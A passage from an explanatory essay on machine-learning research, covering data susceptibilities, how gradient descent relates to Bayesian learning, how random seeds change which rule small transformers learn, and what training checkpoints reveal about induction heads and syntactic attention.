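The free energy formula compares whole solutions. Susceptibilities give a finer view by measuring how much an internal part of a network changes when the training data shifts slightly, such as when a general text collection is moved toward computer code or legal documents. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced them for studying small language models. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how much a material's magnetization changes in response to a weak magnetic field.

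The part might be an attention head, which carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. To describe a head by a number, μ, researchers let its weights vary while all other weights stay fixed, and average the rise in loss over the posterior. A small μ means that the head's weights have a lot of slack. If h lists the proportions of different kinds of data, then for small changes

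dμ = χ dh

Here dh is the change in the data, dμ is the change in the internal measurements, and χ is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each head and a column for each kind of data.

Researchers can measure χ without retraining the network. They sample many slightly altered copies of the trained network and check whether the copies in which a head adds more loss also tend to do worse on a particular word. If so, giving that word more weight in the data makes those copies less probable, and μ falls. The susceptibility χ is minus the covariance between the loss the head adds and the loss on that word.

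Wang and Murfet run the equation in the other direction. They start from a wanted change in structure and solve for the change in data:

dh = χ† dμ

χ† is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the data when several would work. Suppose that one more unit of code raises μ by 2 for the first head and by 1 for the second, while one more unit of legal text raises μ by 1 for the second head only. To raise μ by 1 for the first head without changing it for the second, a developer would add half a unit of code and remove half a unit of legal text.

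In Software 2.0 terms, this is a proposal to edit the source code by calculation. It has limits that are visible in the equation. Some structures don't respond to any available change in the data, so no reweighting can produce them. Others respond so weakly that the calculated changes are large, but the equation is accurate only for small ones.

There is some evidence that susceptibilities pick up real structure. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped words in context by their susceptibilities in a language model with 14 million weights and found 510 interpretable clusters. Of these, 50.8% matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activations into interpretable pieces. The clusters also stayed coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion weights. When Wang and Murfet changed the data in their experiments, the networks mostly moved in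 the predicted direction, but their models had at most a few million weights, and they say the method requires a lot of computation.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

Everything so far concerns the posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to ordinary training.

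Gradient descent can stay at a solution that the posterior all but excludes, as it did when the fines network got stuck charging nothing. That solution's λ is 0, the lowest possible value, because all nearby weights have the same loss. But its errors are so large that, if the receipts are accurate to about a cent, the log-odds against it are over 100,000.

Random noise would help by eventually pushing the weights into a region where the gradient isn't zero. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains why even tiny amounts matter. Training forever without noise can end in a different state than training forever with noise and then reducing the noise to zero, and only the second procedure matches the posterior. Ordinary training gets noise from using a random batch of examples at each step, but in the stuck network every batch has a gradient of zero. SGLD adds its own noise and in principle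 samples from the posterior, but Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that this would take an unrealistically long time for deep networks.

Mathematicians have narrowed the gap under simplifying assumptions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyzed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a random batch of data. With a constant step size, SGD moves toward an optimum and then bounces around it, and with suitable tuning the weights it visits approximate the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker object in *Almost Bayesian* (2025) that this analysis requires a bowl-shaped minimum. They instead model late training as diffusion through a porous material, and conclude that SGD settles into a distorted version of the posterior because some good weights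 are hard for it to reach. Their result assumes that training approaches a steady state, and it doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies where noisy training drifts once the loss is zero. In an example with two weights, x and y, and a loss of x⁴y², the loss is zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0, so the perfect solutions form a cross. The coefficient λ is 1/4 along the line x = 0 and 1/2 along the line y = 0. Larsson argues heuristically that a run starting on the line y = 0 drifts to the center of the cross, moves onto the line x = 0, where λ is lower, and stays there. Larsson derives a similar pull for a broad class of losses, but has not proved that training converges to the derived motion. The result also requires noise of equal strength in every direction, which SGD doesn't have,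 and it excludes units like the max(0, …) in the fines network.

Experiments on individual runs give partial support. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue lists of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule drawn from a fixed set. A network could memorize the set or use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for new rules. Memorizing gave a slightly lower loss but, for larger sets, a higher λ. With 16 to 128 rules in the set, the networks first approached ridge regression and later switched to memorizing, much as the advantage passes from A to B in the worked example.

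With 362 rules or more, the networks never left ridge regression, although the Bayesian formula predicts that they always will, given enough data. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity or training time, or that the two kinds of learning may differ here, but they reached no firm conclusion.

Their comparison also uses training steps in place of n. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, warn against this when the dataset is fixed, because the posterior then doesn't change during training. They use λ to rank solutions, and attribute the timing of a network's moves between them to the dynamics of training. They study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new examples only much later. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and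 then fell as performance on new examples improved, which is consistent with a move to a simpler solution.

Their formulas fit less well. For the network they plotted, the formula for the general solution gives 80,896 and the one for memorizing gives at most 27,136, which is the reverse of the measured trend. This is probably because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues caution that their value for the general solution is a reference point and that the true coefficient may be lower.

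Some uses of the theory depend less on this question. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies a "local Bayesian model", a posterior with a penalty for moving away from the weights that training has reached. Such measurements describe the region around those weights, however training reached them. Predicting what retraining on different data would produce does depend on how training finds a solution. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their reasoning assumes SGD finds the solutions the posterior favors, which they call a hypothesis, not a theorem.

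The most direct test is to train many networks and compare how often each solution appears with its posterior probability. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did this for a range of architectures and datasets, and found that the posterior was the main factor determining which functions SGD learned. Smaller differences remained and varied with settings such as batch size and optimizer. Scherlis and Belrose still think that real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior, because the match breaks down among neighboring weights. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that the chance of landing in a whole region of good solutions is proportional to the region's volume under the prior.

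Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on a toy dataset and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD reached one cluster more often than the posterior implied. After they corrected for how hard each region was to reach, the two distributions agreed almost exactly. But they chose the scale of that correction to best fit the SGD results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the scale in advance.

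## Training repeatedly on the same data and loss

If data and loss were a network's source code, two training runs that share them should produce programs that do the same thing. Researchers have tested this by training the same kind of network dozens or hundreds of times. The networks usually perform about equally well on inputs like those in training, but they can follow different rules on inputs for which the training data don't determine the right output, even when the runs differ only in their random seeds.

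### Two rules for parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Their training data fit two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule adds that no parenthesis may close before a matching one has opened. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols, a string of n symbols is true under each rule when

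counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

The string `))((` has two parentheses of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule. It is false under the nesting rule, because the running balance, o(j) − c(j), must never drop below zero, and here it goes −1, −2, −1, 0.

No string like this occurs in the training data. Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and the other half satisfy neither, so a network can label all of them correctly with either rule.

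| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First symbol opens | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | yes | training |
| `()))` | false | false | yes | training |
| `))()` | false | false | no | training |
| `))((` | true | false | no | test only |
| `())(` | true | false | yes | test only |

The training set contained 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols, and every run went through it five times. The runs covered all combinations of one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights toward zero during training. For each combination, Li and colleagues used five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

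The out-of-distribution test consisted of 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting, all of which a network would accept if it only counted and reject if it checked nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted every string. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90%, though only three rejected every one.

Another 18 networks accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis, a rule that the experiment had not been designed around. This rule gives the wrong answer for about half of the false training strings, but the networks were almost always right on the training data, so they can't have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the finished network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had given the same pattern of answers earlier in training. Saphra, a coauthor,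 had warned about such leftovers in her essay on training history.

The clusters are clear, but Li and colleagues' description of rule-following as categorical, meaning that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, seems too strong for these results. Only 53% of the runs ended up rejecting at most 20% or at least 80% of the test strings, and the 18 first-symbol networks account for a small part of the rest.

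### Depth, weight decay and luck

The number of layers strongly affected which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and 61 of the 66 perfect counters had one layer. Two-layer networks tended toward the nesting rule. Three-layer networks varied the most. Of the 90, 20 rejected less than a tenth of the test strings and 13 rejected at least nine tenths.

The effect of weight decay depended on the network's depth. All 60 one-layer networks trained with it learned to count, while 18 of the 30 trained without it used the first symbol. Weight decay favored nesting in two-layer networks and counting in three-layer networks. If weight decay pushes networks toward simpler solutions, as people often say, then which rule is simpler depends on the network. This is consistent with singular learning theory, in which a rule's local learning coefficient depends on the architecture.

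The number of attention heads had no detectable effect. But when Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a string one symbol at a time, every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings. The architecture can therefore determine which rule a network learns when the data fit both rules, so Karpathy was right to list it as part of the source.

With the architecture and settings fixed, changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases. The two kinds of randomness had about the same influence. Every run used the same 200,000 strings, so the strings alone, without their order, can't explain these differences.

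A second experiment, by Li and colleagues, isolates the seed's effect better. It studied 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million weights each, that turn English statements into questions. The networks shared an architecture and training settings and differed essentially only in their seeds. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb always belonged to the main clause, so a network could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules produce different questions from "The clerk who doesn't smile does read." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't the clerk who smile does read?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does the clerk who doesn't smile read?"

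All 79 networks made no errors on the kind of sentence they were trained on. On the new kind of sentence, the published figures imply that 53 networks favored the main auxiliary and 26 favored the first one. All the runs used the same data, loss and architecture, but about a third produced a network with the wrong grammar.

### Predicting the rule from attention

The finished networks contained clues to the rule, even though the recipe didn't determine it. An attention head assigns a weight to each position in its input. Li and colleagues looked at these weights at the end of each parentheses string, where the network produces its answer. In some heads, the weights separated the positions with a negative running balance from the rest.

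These heads came in two main types. A violation-detecting head attends most to positions where the balance is negative, which are the first three in `))((`. A sign-matching head does this only if the balance is also negative at the end of the string. `))((` ends at zero, so this head attends most to the fourth position.

Li and colleagues used only strings like those in training to check the 180 networks with two or three layers for attention heads that reliably separated the positions. Of the networks that had such a head, 96% rejected most of the test strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of the test strings had no such head, perhaps because a transformer can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

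A network's training settings predicted nesting better than its attention heads did, except when the combination of settings was unfamiliar. Li and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a nesting network above another network, so guessing scores 0.5. On networks held out at random, the attention heads scored 0.85, and depth, number of heads and weight decay together scored 0.95. When the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had never been fitted on, the attention heads scored 0.73 and the settings scored 0.54.

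Heads could predict which rule a network followed without carrying out that rule. Li and colleagues replaced each network's attention weights with equal weights for all positions and repeated the test. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the badly nested strings, as expected if those heads help to check nesting. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had worked against the nesting rule even though their presence predicted it.

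Li and colleagues can't yet explain this, but they conjecture that sign-matching heads are either side effects of learning to check nesting or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A malfunction is plausible because every test string ends with a balance of zero, so a sign-matching head attends most to positions that obey the nesting rule and less to those that break it. In the question experiment, removing the attention pattern that predicted the main-auxiliary rule changed the results by less than one percentage point.

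Equalizing the attention weights also lowered accuracy on strings like those in training by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested the networks only on such strings could have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. An explanation of a circuit may therefore pass tests on training-like inputs but fail on inputs where different training runs disagree.

### Earlier experiments with repeated runs

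The same problem had appeared in a practical language task several years earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs all started from the same trained copy of BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the examples.

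All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Most of the variation was in sentences with overlapping words, and the models were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories.

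A change much smaller than a new seed can have a similar effect. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained image classifiers with every source of randomness fixed, then changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one altered network was 41.27% accurate and the original was 30.85% accurate. Both finished at about 90%.

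The networks had similar final scores but made different predictions. Across 100 runs that differed only by such a change, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. With entirely different starting weights, they disagreed on 10.7%. In linear models, which have no hidden layers, changing one bit left every test prediction the same.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined when this sensitivity occurs. They copied an image classifier at different points in training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with identical arithmetic. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same small changes had much less effect when made after just 0.5% of training.

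This seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen's finding that final accuracy varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness only after a tenth of training. But they kept the randomness on for the rest of the run, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once, and a network may recover from one small disturbance but still drift under continual ones.

Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the copies were the same program with its neurons in a different order, like the reordered units in the fines network. They reordered one copy's neurons to match the other's, then moved the weights in a straight line from the first copy to the second. The loss still rose along this line, which suggests the networks had learned different things, although a better way of matching neurons might have removed the rise. Networks that had already been trained once were far more stable during fine-tuning,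 but for some language models, longer initial training made fine-tuning less stable.

### Larger models and ordinary text

Experiments with language models trained from scratch are more reassuring. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using nine new seeds for each size. With the existing runs, this gave ten runs per size. The seed changed both the starting weights and the way documents were packed into batches. Average test performance was similar across runs of the same size, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss had jumped during training.

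Van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of them.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that these models assign to possible next words. Runs with different seeds first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then less alike as they began to use context. From about step 2,000 of 143,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had started.

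The runs agreed most on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", while their predictions for rare words were further apart at the end of training than at the start. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott reports similar patterns for other behaviors, such as the choice between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". Trott speculates that these patterns arise because larger models are converging on the same underlying account of language.

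Larger models also learn particular skills more reliably. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from the same family could continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs learned the task at 160 million and 410 million weights, while some runs of smaller models never did.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the amount of relevant data matters too. They took a language model with 500 million weights, randomized its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs failed to produce valid answers. At 10%, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that did at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 did about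 as well as guessing or better. A model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded consistently at 10%, but it also went through the data five times instead of twice, so its size may not be the only reason.

These results show that more capacity and more evidence can make runs agree on what can be learned from the data. Larger models may still differ where the data leave the answer open. In the parentheses experiment, the three-layer networks were the largest transformers and also the most varied.

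### Data compared with architecture

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for treating data as the main ingredient. In *LLMs on the Line*, they used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how a language model's loss on general text relates to its loss on question-answering tests. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially. Changing the architecture had little effect, and changing the model's size or optimizer settings had almost none.

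One comparison used Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Both models had about 420 million weights and had trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Their average losses on the tests were as follows:

| Training data | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted material | 4.70 | 4.68 |
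| C4, general web pages | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching architectures changed the average by at most 0.16. Switching from FineWeb-Edu to either of the other two datasets raised it by 0.64 to 0.87, although those two gave similar results.

This is good evidence about average performance, but it doesn't show that the two architectures learned the same program. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models with similar losses also have similar behavior and internal representations. Such models might not, since Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers had nearly equal accuracy but disagreed on a tenth of the images.

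The result also doesn't contradict the parentheses experiment, where architecture mattered a great deal. In that experiment, the training data provided no evidence about the choice that the badly nested strings tested, whereas a large collection of text provides at least some evidence for the knowledge and skills that the question-answering tests measured.

### What has to be added to data and loss

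Besides the data and loss, a recipe that gives the same weights every time has to fix the architecture, the optimizer's settings, the length of training, the starting weights, the order of the data and any other random choices, such as which images to flip.

It also has to fix the order of the arithmetic. Computers round their results, so in a common number format (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, this is typically why training isn't repeatable. The model's developers wrote software that keeps the order fixed with little loss of speed, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes their training system as deterministic from end to end. *Reproducibility is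 the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact repeatability for large models is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

Most uses of a network don't need identical weights. The data, the loss and a large enough model may be nearly sufficient for good average performance on inputs the data cover well. To get the network to follow a particular rule on other inputs, developers can add examples that distinguish that rule from others, such as `))((` with the label "false", but only for gaps that somebody has noticed. Otherwise, the rule the network learns can depend on every part of the training recipe.

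A complete recipe determines what the network will do, which is one of the four roles of source code. But it is hard to read or edit. A programmer can reword a comment and get the same binary, while changing one starting weight in the tenth decimal place can change a classifier's answers for a tenth of its test images. Nobody can tell from a seed of 42 whether the network will count parentheses or check their nesting without training it and testing the result.

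## What intermediate stages of training reveal

Repeated runs show that training can have several outcomes, but not how a particular run reached its result. Researchers study this by examining that run's checkpoints in order. Two changes that appear at the same checkpoint needn't be cause and effect, so the more convincing studies also intervene in training.

### Heads that continue a repeated sequence

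Suppose a text begins "Ana Ruiz returned two books. Ana". Most readers would expect "Ruiz" next. A transformer can make this prediction with two attention heads. If each word is one token, a head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next, so the position of "Ruiz" records that "Ana" came before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, compares the current token, "Ana", with these records, finds the match at "Ruiz", and makes "Ruiz" a more likely next token. This works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the training data need not have mentioned Ana Ruiz.

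*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models came only 1 or 2% of the way through training.

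Some predictions got worse during training. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

One-layer models can't chain two attention heads, so they never formed induction heads, and they never got much better at in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single head could combine information from a token and the one before it. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads after training removed almost all in-context learning.

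The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues did no such removals on their full-scale models, and for some of those models they had only 15 checkpoints. They also warned that their argument was stronger for the moment of transition than for the end of training, because a lot can change inside a model while its score stays constant.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied the transition in two-layer networks. Each example showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then one of the characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. The labels changed from example to example, so memorizing them didn't help. The network guessed between the two labels for a while, then its accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

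To explain the jump, Singh and colleagues supplied parts of the computation ready-made from the start of training. When they supplied everything needed to find the right label, the network smoothly learned to copy it to the output. When they supplied the first layer's computation and the copying, it learned the matching almost as smoothly. The jump seems to come from having to learn all the parts together.

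A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Suppose training must find three numbers whose product is 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². The slope of the loss with respect to a has size (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope is about 0.01. If a is still 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the slope is 0.9, about 90 times as steep. Each part therefore improves very slowly until the others are in place, and then they all improve quickly.

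The finished network also had more induction heads than it needed. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most about 1%. The strongest head reached about 98% accuracy alone, and the others together did about as well without it. Singh and colleagues found this redundancy by testing the finished network, but they learned that the spare heads sped up learning only when they trained networks with a single second-layer head, which also solved the task but took longer to learn it.

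### When in-context learning fades

In-context learning doesn't always last. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues used a similar task but kept each character's label fixed throughout training, so that a network could either read the label from the context or memorize it. They tested checkpoints by swapping the two labels in the context. Early in training, the networks gave the swapped label, which showed that they were reading the context, but later they gave the memorized one. Their final strategy was a hybrid, in which they used memory to choose between the labels in the context.

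To locate the change, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints of the same run. Once induction heads had formed, putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints made little difference. The change was in the first layer, whose heads stopped copying from the previous token and began attending to their own position. The second-layer heads remained, but the other strategy now used them.

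The finished two-layer network depended heavily on both layers, even though a one-layer network can learn the final strategy. Blocking the first layer's influence on where the second layer attended cut accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, when guessing would give 50%. Researchers could discover this dependence from the finished weights, but not why training produced it. The likely reason is that the second layer formed while it was also part of an in-context strategy that did need two layers.

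In larger language models, other attention heads take over some of the in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving a word's opposite. In seven Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the opposite direction.

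Yin and Steinhardt then gave finished models prompts with ten worked examples. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function vector heads stayed. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, removing induction heads usually did more damage than removing function vector heads. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as in-context learning.

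Yin and Steinhardt removed heads only from finished models, so they didn't measure whether reliance on induction heads declines during training. Biderman and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as showing that models rely less on induction heads as they memorize tasks in their weights. The evidence doesn't show memorization either, because function vector heads still get the task from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads can develop without them.

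Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights guessing on artificial token sequences. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing only the strongest one had a clear effect in three small models but little or none in the GPT-2 family.

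Researchers have also tried to stop induction heads from forming. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) randomized the heads' weights partway through training, and the model ended up with more induction heads than usual. Some models trained with a penalty on the usual attention pattern still learned to copy, by getting the information from a neighboring position. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave its models a built-in copying component. On one test they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. Copying apparently lowers the loss on the training text so much that networks learn to do it one way or another, while the architecture affects which parts do the copying.

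### Grammar in attention before grammar in use

Some attention heads in BERT, the language model from the repeated fine-tuning experiment, link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Researchers had seen this in finished models and found that removing these heads did more harm than removing others. But Saphra warned that such damage may only mean that the network is fragile. Across seeds, models with more of this syntactic attention also weren't reliably better at grammar.

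*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied how syntactic attention develops in BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop. The models began to improve quickly only after that on BLiMP, a test in which the model must pick the grammatical sentence from two similar ones.

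To test whether one depended on the other, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were as follows:

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy | Score on other language tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
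| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic attention lowered BLiMP accuracy and prevented its sudden rise, which supports a causal role for this attention. Chen and colleagues' claim that it is necessary for grammatical ability is a little strong. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, so the suppressed models had learned a fair amount of grammar some other way, and Chen and colleagues concede that models eventually find alternatives for some abilities. The penalty also discouraged the models from using a word's grammatical neighbors at all. These are often the best clues to a hidden word, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from losing that information.

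The effects of temporarily suppressing syntactic attention would be hard to guess from any finished model. A short period of suppression slightly improved the loss, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. At around step 6,000, suppressed models began to improve by another strategy. If the penalty continued well past that point, syntactic attention never rose sharply, even after the penalty ended. The worst models were those whose penalty ended during the switch to the other strategy. All the models had the same training data, and the same loss function once the penalty ended, but the difference early in training still affected the result.

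### Neurons that respond to one class

The cat neurons that Saphra used as a warning about finished networks have a similar history. Researchers measure a neuron's selectivity by comparing its average activation for its favorite class, m, with its average for all other classes, r:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. One that responds only to cats scores 1.

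*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked class selectivity in ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 90 passes through ImageNet. In the early and middle parts of the network, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and fell over the next few. In the finished network, removing the most selective neurons from these parts did less harm than removing neurons at random. In the last part of the network, however, selectivity stayed high and the selective neurons mattered throughout training, as one would expect so close to the output.

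Removing selective neurons from the early and middle parts of the network did more damage at early checkpoints than at later ones, although removing random neurons was worse at every stage. Ranadive and colleagues also trained networks with a strong penalty on selectivity in those parts. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was lower throughout training. When it began after one to five passes through the training data, the networks did almost as well as ordinary ones. They conclude that the selective neurons in these parts remain from a brief period when the network needed them.

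Earlier experiments in which discouraging selectivity did no harm or even helped used smaller networks and milder penalties. Ranadive and colleagues also found that a mild penalty made little difference, so the results may not conflict.

It is less certain that the early networks needed selectivity itself, because strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four passes also made the networks much worse. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks normally learn about the right amount of selectivity, but any strong interference might be harmful that early. Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers are most sensitive to small changes at the start of training. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that early layers provide later ones with a crude shortcut to the answer while the network still behaves almost linearly, but they say the mechanism is still unknown.

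### Following features through training

These studies began with a structure that researchers already knew. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) searched more broadly, using 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. It used a crosscoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder, to split the activations of many checkpoints into one shared list of features. The crosscoder also gives each feature's strength at every checkpoint, which shows when the feature appears and whether it lasts.

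Some features were present in the random starting weights. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and persisted for much of training. In a sample of 100 features that a language model rated for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

In the larger model, Ge and colleagues found that features responding to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction depends on information about previous tokens. But Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads by about step 1,000. They scored where heads attend in repeated random text, while Ge and colleagues looked for patterns in the activations of one middle layer. A date for when induction arises is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

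Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature contributed to tasks such as matching a verb to its subject, and tested the estimates by removing features. Removing a feature can show whether a checkpoint uses it, but not whether later abilities needed it to develop. Testing that would require intervening during training, as Chen and colleagues did.

Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Tigges and coauthors followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. The general mechanisms stayed the same, but the neurons taking part changed considerably, so a description that names particular neurons may hold for only one stage of one run. Biderman and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Kangaslahti and coauthors found that a loss curve can look smooth even when particular skills improve suddenly. These gains become visible when researchers separate the loss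 by type of example.

### What history adds to the finished weights

The reply to Saphra still holds, since a finished network's behavior depends only on its present weights. For questions about that behavior, training history is only a guide to where to look, and tests on the finished network can contradict it. When induction heads formed suggested that they accounted for most in-context learning, but removing them from large finished models barely affected performance on many tasks. Researchers also knew that finished networks could do without most class-selective neurons before anyone traced when those neurons formed.

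The starting weights are a useful control because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even from an untrained network. Finding a plausible feature therefore isn't enough to show that it came from training.

A network's training history adds knowledge when the question is about training itself. We can't tell from the finished weights whether BERT would have learned grammar without syntactic attention, because that depends on what would have happened in a different training run. This matters to anyone training another network. A developer who saw that a finished image classifier hardly needs its class-selective neurons might strongly suppress them from the start of the next run, and would probably get a worse classifier.

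## Changing the training data and observing the result

If a dataset is source code, developers should be able to change a network by editing its data, and to predict what the new network will do by reading the edited data. Several groups have edited datasets and trained models on the results. Their edits often change the models' behavior a great deal, but it is hard to predict how by reading the data.

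### Giving repeated sequences more or less weight

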